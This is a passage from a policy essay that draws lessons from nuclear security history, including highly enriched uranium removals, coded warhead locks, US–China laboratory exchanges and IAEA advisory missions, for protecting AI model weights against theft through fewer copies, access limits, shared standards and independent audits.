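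Venezuela was missing from that list, and Kutchesfahani and Davenport had described South America as free of HEU. But according to NNSA (2026), the American agency in charge of nuclear weapons and non-proliferation, American, British and Venezuelan teams removed 13.5 kg of uranium enriched above the 20% threshold from a Venezuelan reactor in spring 2026. The reactor had stopped its research in 1991. IAEA inspectors may have known about the uranium, but members of the public who relied on published counts did not.

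### How much uranium went back

Accounts of the summits' results differ on the amount removed, giving either over 1,500 kg or almost 3,000 kg. Totals for longer periods, such as those from the James Martin Center, NNSA and the trade magazine Nuclear Engineering International, vary even more.

| Source | What it covers | Period | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies | American-supplied HEU returned to the United States | 1996 to about 2017 | Nearly 1,200 kg |
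| James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies | Soviet-supplied HEU returned to Russia from 14 countries | 2002 to about 2017 | Nearly 2,160 kg |
| Nuclear Engineering International | HEU that American agencies helped to return, from 33 countries and territories | To August 2017 | 6,275 kg |
| NNSA | HEU and plutonium that the agency removed, or whose disposal it confirmed | 1996 to May 2026 | Over 7,350 kg |

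The smaller totals include only fuel of one origin that was returned to the country that supplied it. NNSA also counts plutonium and material that a country disposed of without shipping it back. The starting year matters too, since a total beginning in 1996 leaves out the 581 kg of weapons-grade uranium that American teams removed from a poorly guarded site in Kazakhstan in 1994. The two summit figures probably differ for reasons like these, in which case both could be right.

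NNSA's total is less than 1% of the world's HEU, most of which is in weapons programmes. But it is more than the unirradiated HEU remaining in countries without nuclear weapons, which IPFM estimates at about four tonnes. The work has therefore cleared much of the material outside the nuclear-armed states but barely affected the stocks inside them.

The removal of civilian HEU has also slowed. Before Venezuela gave up all of its civilian HEU, no country had done so for eight years. For the 2027 budget year, the Department of Energy plans to remove 15 kg from partner countries or confirm its disposal.

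### American and Chinese engineers in Ghana

China had sold Miniature Neutron Source Reactors, small reactors for research and training, to Ghana, Iran, Nigeria, Pakistan and Syria. Ghana's reactor ran on about a kilogram of 90% enriched uranium. At an industry meeting in Beijing in 2009, American and Chinese officials agreed to convert the reactors. According to Pomper, they worked out a deal over the next year in which the United States would pay $1.7 million and build a facility in China to test the new cores, and China would pay for converting the reactors it had sold.

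The engineers converted a prototype in China in 2016, then Ghana's reactor in 2017. A plane took Ghana's uranium back to China that August. Nigeria's reactor started up on its new fuel in November 2018. The operators in both African countries and experts from the IAEA took part in the project. As of June 2020, the reactors in Iran, Pakistan, Syria and the Chinese city of Shenzhen still ran on HEU.

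The amounts of uranium were tiny, since even if the five exported reactors each held as much as Ghana's, the total would be about a fifth of what the IAEA estimates one bomb requires. But the work continued while the two governments clashed over trade and the South China Sea. It helped that the exported reactors were civilian and in other countries, so neither side had to open its own sensitive sites to the other.

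The nearest equivalent to uranium stocks is the copies of weights that American and Chinese companies keep on servers in third countries. The two governments could agree on how many of these server locations there should be and what protection each needs before they discuss anything inside their own borders.

### Why operators gave up their uranium

Converting a reactor to run without highly enriched uranium (HEU) costs money and can interrupt years of experiments, while most of the benefit goes to people other than the operator. Governments therefore had to compensate operators. American officials still offer replacement fuel and other incentives to countries that give up HEU. Offers to take back used fuel also mattered, because an operator who missed the chance might have to guard and store radioactive waste for decades.

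A 1992 amendment to American law put some pressure on foreign reactors by letting them buy American HEU only if they committed to switching to LEU as soon as possible. American exports had already fallen from nearly three tonnes a year in the late 1960s to a few tens of kilograms or less by the early 1990s. Prestige helped at the end, when twelve countries announced together at the 2014 summit that they had cleared their territory of HEU.

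Reactor operators also wanted assurance that their competitors would have to convert. Under the principle that supporters of the American programme called universality, every reactor that could convert had to do so, and nobody would build a new one that needed HEU. That way, no laboratory would lose its best scientists to a rival that had kept HEU.

Medical isotope producers lacked that assurance, and they converted slowly. Hospitals use one isotope, molybdenum-99, in millions of scans a year. Producers found it cheaper to make with HEU, so a company that converted first risked being undercut. In 2005 Congress relaxed the 1992 rule for producers in Canada and Europe. In 2012 governments promised to finish converting the major producers by 2015, but they missed the date. The United States paid producers extra for isotopes made without HEU. All the major producers have now converted, and the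 industry, which used 40 to 50 kg of HEU a year around 2000, uses none.

### Who held out

Belarus had agreed to send its remaining HEU to Russia before the 2012 summit. It stopped cooperating in August 2011 because the United States had imposed sanctions on it, according to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Civilian HEU* (2019). The report estimates the remaining stock at 80 to 280 kg. South Africa has kept an estimated 700 to 750 kg and does not disclose the amount. It has not needed HEU to make isotopes since its plant switched to LEU in 2017, but it may want to keep the uranium as a bargaining asset or as a matter of sovereignty.

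Richer countries also resisted. At a 1995 conference on the Non-Proliferation Treaty, Germany fought a proposal that nobody should build new civilian reactors requiring HEU, because it was planning one near Munich, which it later built.

The United States has not finished its own conversions because six of its high-performance research reactors need a denser LEU fuel that scientists are still developing. The Department of Energy's *FY 2026 Congressional Justification* (2025) proposed ending that effort to make room for "higher priority national security work". Congress provided extra money for it anyway, which the department expects to spend through 2027. An operator in Belgium or Japan might reasonably ask why it had to convert before the American reactors did.

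Russia has the world's largest stock of highly enriched uranium (HEU), about 680 tonnes according to *Russia's use and stockpiles of highly enriched uranium pose significant nuclear risks* (2017). That year it was the only country making HEU for export. It also uses HEU in nuclear-powered icebreakers.

Naval fuel is the largest exception. HEU lets designers build a small reactor that runs for decades, so the newest American submarines never need refuelling. India is producing HEU for its naval reactors. Navies can manage without HEU, since China's naval reactors run on LEU, but no agreement requires them to. Frank von Hippel, a physicist at Princeton, estimated that about seven tonnes of weapons-grade uranium were in use outside weapons and thought the world could phase it out within a few decades, Exchange Monitor reported.

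### Fewer copies and fewer people

A developer can store weights in fewer places, give fewer people access to them and keep fewer old copies. The first two measures are standard advice. RAND urged companies to reduce the number of people authorised to access weights, and in a later study it observed that a company can centralise weights on secured servers, whereas know-how spreads through conversations and documents. The comparison with reactor fuel is an inference.

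The useful things to count when reducing copies of weights are the separate sites where weights are present and the copies that remain in storage, including backups and versions that researchers made for an experiment and forgot. Copies in server memory are less useful to count. A popular model may run on thousands of servers at once, each with a complete copy, but the developer needs that many to serve its customers, and the copies disappear when the servers shut down.

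Developers have reasons to keep retired models, even though deleting them seems easy compared with reducing uranium stocks. Researchers may want to study an old model later, and Anthropic promised in 2025 to preserve the weights of its released models for as long as the company exists. A developer could keep such a promise by storing one encrypted copy on a disk with no network connection, and then delete the copies on its working servers.

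Remote access, in which customers use a model on the developer's servers, is the counterpart of low-enriched fuel. In October 2023 OpenAI said it gave its unreleased weights to no outside company except Microsoft and offered everyone else remote access, according to VentureBeat's *Why Anthropic and OpenAI are obsessed with securing LLM model weights*. The number of places that store OpenAI's weights has probably grown since, because OpenAI now sells its models through Amazon's cloud too.

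Developers can also limit what each customer may do with a model. *Policy Approaches*, from the US government agency NTIA, describes "structured access", in which a customer might be allowed to run a model but not train it further. Most customers could do their work this way, just as reactor operators who accepted LEU could still do nearly all their experiments. A determined customer can copy some of the model's abilities through distillation, but nobody can steal a complete model from a customer who never had it.

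### What closing sites does to the odds

Suppose that thieves have a 0.5% chance each year of robbing any given site, and that what happens at one site has no effect on the others. With 50 sites, the chance of a year without any theft is 0.995 multiplied by itself 50 times, or about 78%. The chance of at least one theft is therefore about 22%. With 22 sites it is about 10%. (These are the numbers of countries before and after the removals, treated here as if each had one site.)

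This is a fair rough model for uranium, because a burglar who gets past a fence in one country learns little about a vault in another, and the guards don't know each other.

It is misleading for weights because a developer's sites usually run the same software, and the same engineers can often log in to all of them. One software flaw or bribed administrator could give an attacker access to every site in an afternoon. The table compares three invented cases.

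| Assumption | Chance of at least one theft a year, 50 sites | 22 sites |
|---|---|---|
| Each site has a separate 0.5% risk | 22% | 10% |
| All sites share a single 0.5% risk | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Each site has a separate 0.5% risk, and a shared flaw adds 3% | 25% | 13% |

In the second case, closing sites achieves nothing, because a thief who can enter one can enter them all. In the third, which is probably closer to the truth, closing sites helps, but even a developer with one site would face the 3% risk. To reduce that risk, a developer would have to divide its administrators' powers and use different credentials at each site.

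A thief who copies a model's weights from any one site gets the whole model and gains little from a second theft, while a uranium thief gets only what was in the store and might have to rob several to get enough for a bomb.

It also matters which sites close. If 45 strong sites each have a 0.1% yearly risk of theft and five weak ones each have a 5% risk, the chance of a theft somewhere in a given year is about 26%. Closing 28 of the strong sites reduces it only to about 24%, while closing the five weak ones reduces it to about 4%. The weak sites for uranium were often campus reactors, and the weak sites for weights might be a partner company's servers or a research team's test machines.

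The simple arithmetic fits people somewhat better, since one employee's reasons for stealing usually have little to do with another's. If 1,000 employees could each copy the weights, and each had a one in 10,000 chance of doing so in a year, the chance of at least one theft would be 9.5%. With 50 employees it would be 0.5%. Most staff can do their work with the model's answers alone, without access to the weights.

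### Slower answers, fewer backups and customers abroad

With fewer sites, requests travel further. Light in optical fibre covers about 200,000 km a second, so a round trip between Singapore and a server in Virginia, roughly 15,500 km away, takes at least 0.16 seconds. Someone waiting several seconds for a written answer would barely notice the delay. A voice assistant would feel slower, and a program that sends 1,000 requests one after another would take almost three minutes longer. Chips and electricity are a bigger obstacle, because no single site may have enough of either to serve a popular model.

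Fewer sites also make a service more fragile. A power failure at one of two data centres removes half the capacity, or all of it if the other cannot handle the load. A developer can keep an encrypted backup elsewhere and give the key to people other than those who hold the backup, so that a stolen disk alone would be useless. The backup protects against losing the model, but it doesn't keep the service running during an outage.

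Thieves can exploit the confusion of war at any site near the fighting. The Nuclear Threat Initiative points out that Ukraine gave up its highly enriched uranium years before Russia's invasion, and that sites holding it could otherwise have been caught in the crossfire.

The hardest cases are customers who want the weights in their own country. A hospital may be legally unable to send patient records abroad. A foreign defence ministry will not want its questions passing through another country's servers, and any government that relies on remote access could lose it in a dispute. Reactor operators who accepted LEU, by contrast, had the new fuel in their own buildings.

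A developer could meet some of these demands by running its own locked servers inside the customer's country, with its own staff and the same security standard as at home. The customer's data would stay in the country, and the customer could use the model without being able to copy the weights. But each installation adds a site that holds the weights, and the host government could still seize the machines.

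Competition would make it difficult for one country alone to limit foreign copies of weights. If American companies refused to hand over weights to a Gulf state, a Chinese company might offer its own and win the contract. Following the universality rule for reactors, both governments could jointly promise not to let their companies give foreign customers complete copies of the models on their shared list.

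China would find it harder to move weights home under that bargain, because American chip controls have pushed companies such as Alibaba and Moonshot to rent servers abroad. The companies would have to give up computing power that they cannot easily replace. Beijing could fairly ask Washington to relax some of the controls in return. If Washington refused, the two governments could leave the overseas sites open and agree on how each company must protect them.

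## Security help between rivals

The reactor that American and Chinese engineers converted in Ghana belonged to neither country. Help is harder to arrange when the security weakness is in a rival's own laboratories or weapons, because the helper has to explain part of how it protects itself and the recipient has to show a competitor where it is vulnerable. The United States considered giving such help to the Soviet Union, Russia, China and Pakistan. It gave some of this help and refused some, and those decisions are a rough guide to what rivals could share about protecting model weights.

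### A coded lock for Soviet warheads

A permissive action link is a coded lock that prevents unauthorised use of a nuclear weapon. American engineers developed it around 1960, after visitors to NATO air bases saw American bombs on allied aircraft guarded by a single American soldier. One of the visitors was Harold Agnew, a physicist who later directed the Los Alamos nuclear weapons laboratory. In June 1962 President John F. Kennedy ordered the locks for American weapons in Europe.

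The United States wanted the Soviet Union to have permissive action links, the locks that prevent unauthorized use of nuclear weapons. A Soviet officer who fired a missile without orders could start a war that neither government wanted. In December 1962 the Pentagon's general counsel, John McNaughton, described the locks in a public speech. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) reports that the United States shared basic designs with the Soviet Union. According to the paper, this was possible because early links were simple enough to describe without compromising sensitive information about weapons. Soviet engineers could build their own version without showing it to Americans.

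The Americans could not check whether Soviet commanders used the idea. But they gave up almost nothing by explaining it, so it was worth doing even if the Soviets ignored them.

### Russian laboratories after 1991

After the Soviet Union collapsed, a general description was no longer enough. Soviet sites had relied on closed cities, armed guards and fear of the secret police to prevent uranium theft. Many kept their accounts on paper and closed containers with wax seals, so a worker who took a little at a time might go unnoticed for years. Fixing this meant choosing detectors for specific doors, measuring each site's stocks and training staff to run the equipment.

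American and Soviet weapons scientists already knew each other slightly, because in 1988 each side had measured an underground nuclear test at the other's site. Siegfried Hecker, who directed Los Alamos from 1986 to 1997, first visited the Russian weapons laboratories in 1992, and American and Russian laboratories were soon working together directly. *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation* (Hecker, 2026) describes the two sides as peers. The United States had carried out 1,054 nuclear tests and the Soviet Union 715, so neither had much to fear from what the other might learn.

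Even then, some of the help needed little trust. The United States supplied armoured blankets to protect warheads from gunfire in transit, and Russian soldiers could fit them without Americans watching. The accounting systems required Americans to enter Russian buildings, and such visits continued for about two decades, until most of the work ended for political reasons.

### Los Alamos and the Chinese weapons scientists

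In 1982 Agnew, who had left Los Alamos to run a company, became the first Western visitor to Lop Nur, China's nuclear test site. Chinese scientists asked for help with permissive action links, the coded locks on nuclear weapons, and he took the request back to Washington. Officials at the Department of Energy refused, saying that the Non-Proliferation Treaty did not allow it, and Agnew thought them short-sighted. Their reading of the treaty looks doubtful, because its ban on helping others build weapons is meant to prevent new nuclear states, and China was already one of the five recognised ones.

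By 1994 Hecker and his colleagues suspected that Russia had helped China with the locks. They also thought Chinese warheads relied more on careful handling than on safe design, which left the warheads exposed to accidents and terrorists. Hecker found security practices lax or absent at a civilian nuclear institute in Beijing.

His hosts were very open. In 1990 they had shown five Americans around Lop Nur and several weapons laboratories, although they knew that only two were weapons scientists and the other three worked with American intelligence. The US government was more cautious. It approved exchanges between the laboratories in July 1994, but limited them to non-proliferation and the protection of nuclear material, and put a committee from six government bodies in charge of every contact. Hecker found the bureaucracy stifling. The main achievement was a week-long demonstration in Beijing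 in June 1998, where the two sides showed Chinese officials how the parts of a complete system for guarding and accounting for nuclear material work together.

The work stopped the following year. A US House committee led by Christopher Cox concluded that China had stolen design information on the most advanced American warheads. The main evidence came from a Chinese informant who had walked into a CIA office in Taiwan in 1995, and suspicion fell on Los Alamos. A government panel led by Admiral David Jeremiah agreed that China had obtained classified information by spying, but thought it had probably used the information to guide its own designs instead of copying American ones. The panel advised against ending scientific contacts. Few in Washington followed this advice, and the Chinese government broke off contact with the American laboratories.

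Hecker argues that nobody has proved the accusations against Los Alamos. He ran the laboratory for much of the period in question, so he has a reputation to defend. But the Jeremiah panel had no such stake, and it agrees with him that the contacts should continue.

In 2003 both sides wanted to restart their cooperation. General Qian Shaojun, a senior figure in China's weapons programme, asked for an American letter saying that the earlier cooperation had been legal and mutually beneficial. Officials under President George W. Bush would agree to "legal" but not to "beneficial". The cooperation between weapons laboratories never resumed.

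Civilian work continued. American laboratories helped China improve protection at 11 facilities with radioactive material before the 2008 Beijing Olympics, and in 2016 the two governments opened a nuclear security training centre outside Beijing. Hecker writes that he is not sure how much of this reached the military stores, because the Americans had lost their direct connection, but he later writes that security improved at all Chinese nuclear sites. The first statement is easier to defend. Strategic competition has since derailed official engagement on nuclear security as well, according to NTI (2026). NTI brought experts from both countries together at the centre in July 2026.

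### Pakistan's fear of a kill switch

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, American officials worried that extremists might get hold of Pakistani warheads. Physics Today's *U.S. Secretly Aids Pakistan in Guarding Nuclear Arms* (2007), which summarises a New York Times investigation, reports that the United States secretly spent almost $100 million over six years to help Pakistan secure them. According to the newspaper, the money paid for items including helicopters, night-vision goggles, detectors and training.

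The Bush administration debated adding permissive action links and decided not to. Arms Control Wonk's *No PALs For Paks* (2007) quotes the Times reporters as noting that Washington had earlier helped France and Russia with delicate points of nuclear security. The official objection was legal, and it was stronger than in the Chinese case because Pakistan first tested a bomb in 1998, too late to count as a nuclear-weapon state under the treaty.

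According to RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025), some American policymakers also feared that better control would encourage Pakistan to keep its weapons at higher readiness, which would increase the overall danger.

Pakistan was suspicious too. The newspaper Dawn reported fears in Pakistan that American devices in the country's warheads might contain a secret "kill switch" that would let Washington disable the weapons. Pakistan also refused to reveal important details of its arsenal, so the Americans paying to protect it could not tell how effective their spending was. Pakistani officials have since said that their weapons have code locks of Pakistani design.

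### Ideas, skills and trust

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, tries to explain this record in *Keep Your Enemies Safer* (2024). A state often has good reason to make a rival's weapons safer, since an accident or theft could hurt both. Ding argues that whether it can help depends largely on the kind of technology it would have to share.

A country can share a simple security technique with a rival by describing the idea. Once the rival's engineers know that a coded lock is possible and roughly what it does, they can work out the rest at home, and the helper learns nothing about their weapons. A complex technique requires tacit knowledge, the skill that people gain by practice and cannot fully write down. By the 1980s, American engineers were building permissive action links, a type of coded lock, so deep into the warhead that a thief could not bypass them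 without ruining it. An engineer needs to know the warhead to fit one, so experts from both countries would have to work side by side, repeatedly, and each would see things the other would prefer to hide. They will do that only if they trust each other, and that trust usually comes from earlier contact.

| Recipient | What it would have needed | Earlier contact | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union, early 1960s | The idea of a coded lock | Little | The United States explained it |
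| Russia, after 1991 | Security systems fitted to its own sites | Joint test measurements in 1988, then laboratory visits | Years of joint work inside Russian facilities |
| China, 1982 to 1999 | Locks and safety features fitted to its own warheads | Many scientific visits, heavily supervised on the American side | No locks, but help with guarding material |
| Pakistan, after 2001 | Locks fitted to its own warheads | Almost none between weapons experts | No locks, but money, equipment and training |

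The first two cases fit the theory well. The Soviet Union got simple help when there was little trust, and Russia got complicated help when there was a good deal of trust. Pakistan fits too, though either the law or the fear of higher readiness would explain the refusal on its own. The fear is the weaker explanation, because it should also have applied to Soviet missiles, yet it did not stop the Kennedy administration from helping.

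RAND attributes the failure with China to a lack of prior engagement, which fits 1982 better than 1994. By 1994, scientists from the two countries had been visiting one another for more than 15 years, and the Chinese had opened their test site. The scientists trusted each other, but the officials who could veto their work did not. If Ding's theory is right, the officials who approve the work must also trust each other, and trust between experts is a poor substitute.

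The theory also assumes that the recipient wants the help. Chinese colleagues at first told Hecker that nuclear terrorism was not a problem in China, and it took several visits and workshops to persuade them otherwise. Hu Side, who had led the Chinese weapons laboratory, was more interested in basic science, and told Hecker that only about 100 of the laboratory's 20,000 employees worked on protecting nuclear material and related tasks. When Hecker reviewed Russian sources on China's parallel work with Russia's weapons laboratories, he found a lot of weapons-related physics and hardly any mention of security.

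Tacit knowledge also spreads in ways nobody planned. Hecker thinks the Chinese visitors cared less about specific American secrets than about how American laboratories were run, and that China later rebuilt its weapons laboratory along similar lines. If American security engineers spent months inside a Chinese AI company, or Chinese engineers inside an American one, they would come home knowing how the company organises its research as well as how it guards its servers.

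### What sharing each tool would give away

Ding's distinction suggests a way to sort the tools that protect weights. The sorting below is an inference from it, not a published scheme.

| Tool | What can travel as an idea | What closer help would reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Published standards | All of it, since anyone can already read them | Nothing, unless a company says how far it falls short |
| Insider screening | Rules such as two-person approval, and the subjects a check should cover | Which warning signs investigators look for |
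| Limits on outgoing data | The method, and how to choose a limit | A company's real limit and its normal traffic |
| Confidential computing | Specifications and published attacks on them | Unpublished flaws, and who controls the keys |
| Hardware designs | How the parts should connect | Chip know-how that export controls exist to withhold |

Published standards are the closest equivalent to McNaughton's speech. People in China can download RAND's security levels and the SL5 draft for free, and the remaining help would be translating and explaining them.

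The United States and China could agree to screen employees with access to weights every few years, covering debts, criminal records and outside employers. But each country is screening partly for the other's agents, so if it explained how it decides that an answer is suspicious, it would teach the other how to prepare its agents.

Rival companies can share the method for limiting outgoing data without disclosing their actual limits. A company that generates a million tokens a second for its customers sends out about four megabytes a second, because a token of English is roughly four characters. Suppose it caps the connection at 10% above that. A thief using all the spare capacity would get 0.4 megabytes a second and need about 29 days to copy a one-terabyte file. A Chinese company could use this reasoning as easily as an American one. But a spy who knew the actual cap could estimate how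 much business the company does and work out how slowly to steal.

Confidential computing protects weights while a model is running. Ordinarily the weights are unencrypted in a server's memory, where an administrator might copy them. With confidential computing, the data stays encrypted until it reaches a protected part of the chip. Before releasing the key, the owner checks a signed report from the chip showing what software it is running, and refuses if the software is not the approved version. Intel, AMD and Nvidia sell chips that do this, and their documentation is public. In October 2025 academic researchers published a way to forge such reports with less than $1,000 of equipment, though the attacker needs physical access to the server.

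The owner also has to trust the chip's manufacturer, because the signature depends on secrets that the manufacturer put in the chip. This raises the same fear that Pakistan had. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged security risks in a chip the company sold to China, after American politicians had called for location tracking in exported chips. Nvidia replied that its chips had no kill switches or back doors. Chinese officials could hardly check that, so Beijing has reason to refuse a protection that runs only on American chips.

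Hardware designs are among the hardest security measures to share safely, as the later permissive action links were. A tamper-resistant chip that guards the keys to a model's weights is hard to copy from a description. An American company that helped a Chinese one build it would also be teaching it about chips, which the US government has tried for years to prevent. As a compromise, Bucknall and colleagues suggest agreeing on how such devices should connect to the rest of a system. They compare this to international encryption standards, which countries developed together while each kept its own secure products. They warn that joint work would have to stay at that level to avoid exposing anyone's existing weaknesses.

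### Advice from AI researchers

Bucknall and colleagues report that American and Chinese researchers already collaborate more than those of any other pair of countries. In 2017 China overtook Britain as the Americans' most frequent foreign partner on AI safety papers, although most American papers on the subject have no foreign co-author.

The 22 authors assess four areas of AI safety that rivals might work on jointly. For each, they ask whether cooperation would advance AI abilities in general, help the rival catch up, expose sensitive information or create opportunities for harm. They find less risk in methods for verifying claims about AI systems and in shared protocols, which record what all parties already know. Protocols for securing weights are an example of the latter. Shared computing infrastructure and joint testing of models look harder, because computers lent for safety research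 can be used for other training, and testing whether a model helps with biological weapons can draw on state secrets.

Bucknall and colleagues did not try to measure the benefits, so a low-risk area could also be of little use. None of them lists a Chinese institution, and a Chinese team might rank the risks differently. Even protocols are political, since governments and companies use standards bodies to favour their own products. A rival could also hide a back door in a tool that both sides develop. To address this, Bucknall and colleagues propose publishing the code and paying outsiders to find flaws in it.

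RAND is more cautious about technical work, because much AI safety research also makes models better. Training on human ratings can teach a model to refuse dangerous requests, but also to follow Communist Party ideology. Tests of hacking ability can be used to train models to hack. Studies of how models work inside have occasionally led to more efficient designs, which help developers who are short of chips. RAND therefore thinks it safer to discuss subjects such as risk management and incident reporting. The United States might also learn from China about incident reporting, since all three of the Chinese AI regulations that RAND counted in early 2025 required some form of it.

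Protecting weights is a fairly good candidate for cooperation between rivals. Better security does not make a model more capable, so the most common objection to joint safety work, that it helps a rival build better models, hardly applies. The objection about Pakistan might still apply. A Chinese company that trusts its security could deploy its best model more widely, including in the armed forces, and an American official might prefer that the company remain unsure of its security.

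### Shutting out one's own spies

The nuclear cases offer little guidance on what a country loses when the security it helps a rival build keeps out its own spies as well as other thieves. The United States had thousands of warheads and no plan to steal a Soviet one, so a coded lock on a Soviet missile took nothing away from the CIA. Securing Russian uranium did not preserve a Russian lead either, because both countries had had nuclear weapons for decades.

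Nuclear security help gave the United States intelligence, because American scientists who came to improve security saw buildings and met people that satellites could not show them. Hecker calls the exchanges with China one of the few windows into its weapons programme, and regrets losing them. Help with protecting model weights might provide some of the same access if engineers visit each other, but most of the security tools that can be shared as ideas require no visits. A helper that shared only those tools would lose a way into the rival's systems without learning about its AI programme.

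The loss would be unequal because, while American models lead, Chinese spies have more to gain from American companies than American spies have from Chinese ones. Many of the best Chinese models are free to download, and American analysts can learn a lot about a closed one by paying to use it. Neither method would give them unreleased models, versions adapted for the army, or the access they would need to sabotage a training run in a crisis. If China's export controls keep more weights at home, American spies will have more to lose.

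Beijing cannot stop American companies from improving their security, which they are doing anyway to keep Chinese hackers out. A joint standard would hinder Chinese intelligence only to the extent that it made those companies do more than they would have done alone. It would probably add the most at companies with weaker security.

In all four nuclear cases, the country with more experience helped the one with less. The same arrangement, with the United States helping China, would suit AI model weights for now, because the leader gives up little by helping to secure models that are behind its own. Helping would become much less attractive if Chinese models caught up, because the United States would then be protecting models as capable as its own and could not take back the security methods it had explained.

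Both governments also know that security help can be a cover for spying. From 1970 the CIA and West German intelligence secretly owned Crypto AG, a Swiss firm that sold encryption machines to more than a hundred countries, and used it to read its customers' messages. The Soviet Union and China never bought the machines. A Chinese company offered free security software by an American agency would remember Crypto AG, as would an American company offered software by a Chinese agency. Each side can avoid this problem by writing its own software from a public description.

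Sharing information about software flaws would require the greatest sacrifice. Suppose American officials learn of a weakness in software that companies in both countries use to store weights. If they report it, the maker will repair it everywhere, and their own hackers will lose a way into Chinese servers. The US government has a formal process for such decisions, with a charter published in 2017, in which agencies argue over whether to tell the manufacturer or keep the flaw for spying. Since 2021 Chinese rules have required technology companies to report flaws in their products to the industry ministry within 48 hours, and Microsoft has suggested that this rule supplies state hackers with flaws to exploit. An American warning to a Chinese developer might therefore help the hackers it was meant to stop. The two governments could reasonably share only flaws that criminals are already exploiting,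 since those are no longer much of a secret.

American and Chinese engineers could still do something close to the 1998 demonstration in Beijing by building a protected server on neutral ground. They would put an openly released model on it, so that a theft would do no harm. A joint team with the resources of one of RAND's OC3 groups would then try to copy the model's weights despite the access rules and the limit on outgoing data. Companies in both countries could see how the published tools work together, and where they fail, without showing anyone their own servers.

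## Checking protection without exposing it

A demonstration on neutral ground would show that the published tools work, but not that companies in either country use them. To learn whether they do, each government needs evidence about the other's real defences, which would also help thieves. Anyone who knows a site's camera positions, guard shifts and alarm delays has much of what they need to plan a robbery. Since the 1990s, states with nuclear material have dealt with this mainly by letting a few foreign experts look at their defences and having them say little in public afterwards.

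### Visits by invitation

The International Physical Protection Advisory Service (IPPAS), which the IAEA set up in 1995, sends small teams of foreign specialists to countries that ask for them. According to the IAEA's *Strengthening Global Nuclear Security Through IPPAS Missions* (2025), the host picks from five subjects: regulation, nuclear facilities, transport, radioactive sources and computer security. The team reads the rules, interviews officials, visits one or two sites and compares what it finds with the amended Convention and IAEA guidance. It gives its recommendations to the host government in confidence.

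Pakistan's first mission, the 112th overall, ran from 28 September to 9 October 2026. Rediff's *IAEA clean chit for Pakistan's nuclear weapons* (2026) reports that a former head of Morocco's nuclear regulator led the seven-member team, which included experts from China, Romania, Russia and Slovakia. They visited one site in Karachi, where a power reactor closed in 2021. Preparation had begun by September 2024, when Pakistan's regulator, the PNRA, held a three-day workshop on such missions. Participants included staff of the Strategic Plans Division, which looks after the country's warheads.

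The IAEA said publicly that Pakistan had a "robust" regime, "appropriately implemented at the facility visited". The finding on implementation covers only one closed reactor, but Rediff's headline extended it to Pakistan's nuclear weapons, which the mission did not examine.

Five of the nine nuclear-armed states have hosted missions. Britain hosted one at its Sellafield nuclear site and the port of Barrow in 2011 and a follow-up in 2016, according to Daily Energy Insider. France hosted teams in 2011 and 2018. In the United States, one team visited a research reactor near Washington in 2013, and another has since visited a reactor facility at Sandia, a nuclear weapons laboratory. China hosted a mission in 2017, and Associated Press of Pakistan's *Pakistan reaffirms commitment to nuclear safety, security at IAEA Board of Governors* mentions one in Pakistan in 2026. Russia, India, Israel and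 North Korea appear to have hosted none, although Russia lends experts to other countries' missions.

The IAEA's 2017 security mission to China is the best precedent for rivals. Its leader, Joseph Sandoval of Sandia, took his team into a Chinese power plant 18 years after US and Chinese weapons laboratories had broken off contact. Nuclear Engineering International noted that the IAEA gave no details of the team's recommendations, but the Chinese atomic energy authority said the final report commended China, according to China Daily's *UN nuclear watchdog conducts first security advisory mission in China*. The 2026 missions are weaker evidence for cooperation between rivals, because China and Pakistan are close partners and each sent experts to review the other.

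IPPAS teams have no right to enter a country, and nobody penalises a host that ignores their advice. The IAEA states that responsibility for a country's nuclear security "rests entirely with that State". The teams do not review warhead stores or try to break into the sites they review, and they return only if the host asks them to. The IAEA counted 96 reviews in the programme's first 25 years, 22 of them follow-ups, so at least 52 of the 74 original reviews had no return visit.

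Other countries learn little from the reports. Seven hosts have published parts of theirs, according to the *Hiroshima Report 2026* (Hiroshima Organization for Global Peace, 2026), and none of the seven has nuclear weapons. The IAEA also keeps a database of more than 500 good practices from the missions, each added with the host's consent. Only officials named by their governments can use the database, but the IAEA has published a booklet with 100 of the practices. Hosts don't share their failures in this way, although other countries would learn more from them.

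### Laws, classrooms and rankings

Under Article 14 of the Convention, each party files its protection laws with the IAEA, which shares them with all the other parties. Many parties had filed none by the end of 2021. A filed law usefully confirms that the government has given someone a duty to guard the material, but it doesn't show whether they guard it well.

Training centres let specialists from different countries discuss security weaknesses without revealing their own. The IAEA opened one at Seibersdorf, near Vienna, in 2023, and its courses on insider threats use a three-dimensional model of an invented nuclear institute called Shapash. A Russian and an American can spend a week discussing how an employee might steal from Shapash, and each can get a fair idea of how competent the other's people are without learning anything about the other's sites.

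Outsiders also rank countries on nuclear security. Since 2012 the Nuclear Threat Initiative has published the Nuclear Security Index, which scores countries from 0 to 100 using research by the Economist's consulting arm. One ranking covers the risk of theft in countries that hold at least a kilogram of weapons-usable material, and another covers the risk of sabotage at nuclear facilities. The researchers work from public laws, treaty records and published reports, and let governments comment on the data.

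The index mostly measures written rules. In the 2020 edition, Pakistan's score rose seven points, more than that of any other country with weapons-usable material, largely because it had adopted new regulations. The first edition came out six months before the break-in at Y-12 in Tennessee, and no study of published laws could have revealed the broken camera there. But compiling the index requires no government's permission, so it covers North Korea as well as Norway. Governments that want a better score also have a reason to publish more, and some can do so safely. Australia has released a public version of its design basis threat to show what its research reactor can withstand.

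### Auditors in AI companies

An AI developer needs to show its customers and its government that its models are well protected without revealing how, just as a nuclear state does with its neighbours. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) proposes that independent auditors check developers' claims about safety and security, including protection against model theft. It defines four levels of assurance. At the lowest, which matches the best current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. At the highest, they could rule out serious deception. The paper recommends the second level soon for the leading developers and says that nobody can yet carry out audits at the top two.

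These audits handle secrets much as an IPPAS mission does. A few members of the audit team might read the most sensitive documents on the company's premises, under a strict confidentiality agreement. The board gets the full report, a regulator sometimes does, and the public gets a redacted version. The auditors state the conditions under which each finding holds, and the finding lapses when those conditions change, which suits a business that can rebuild its systems within weeks.

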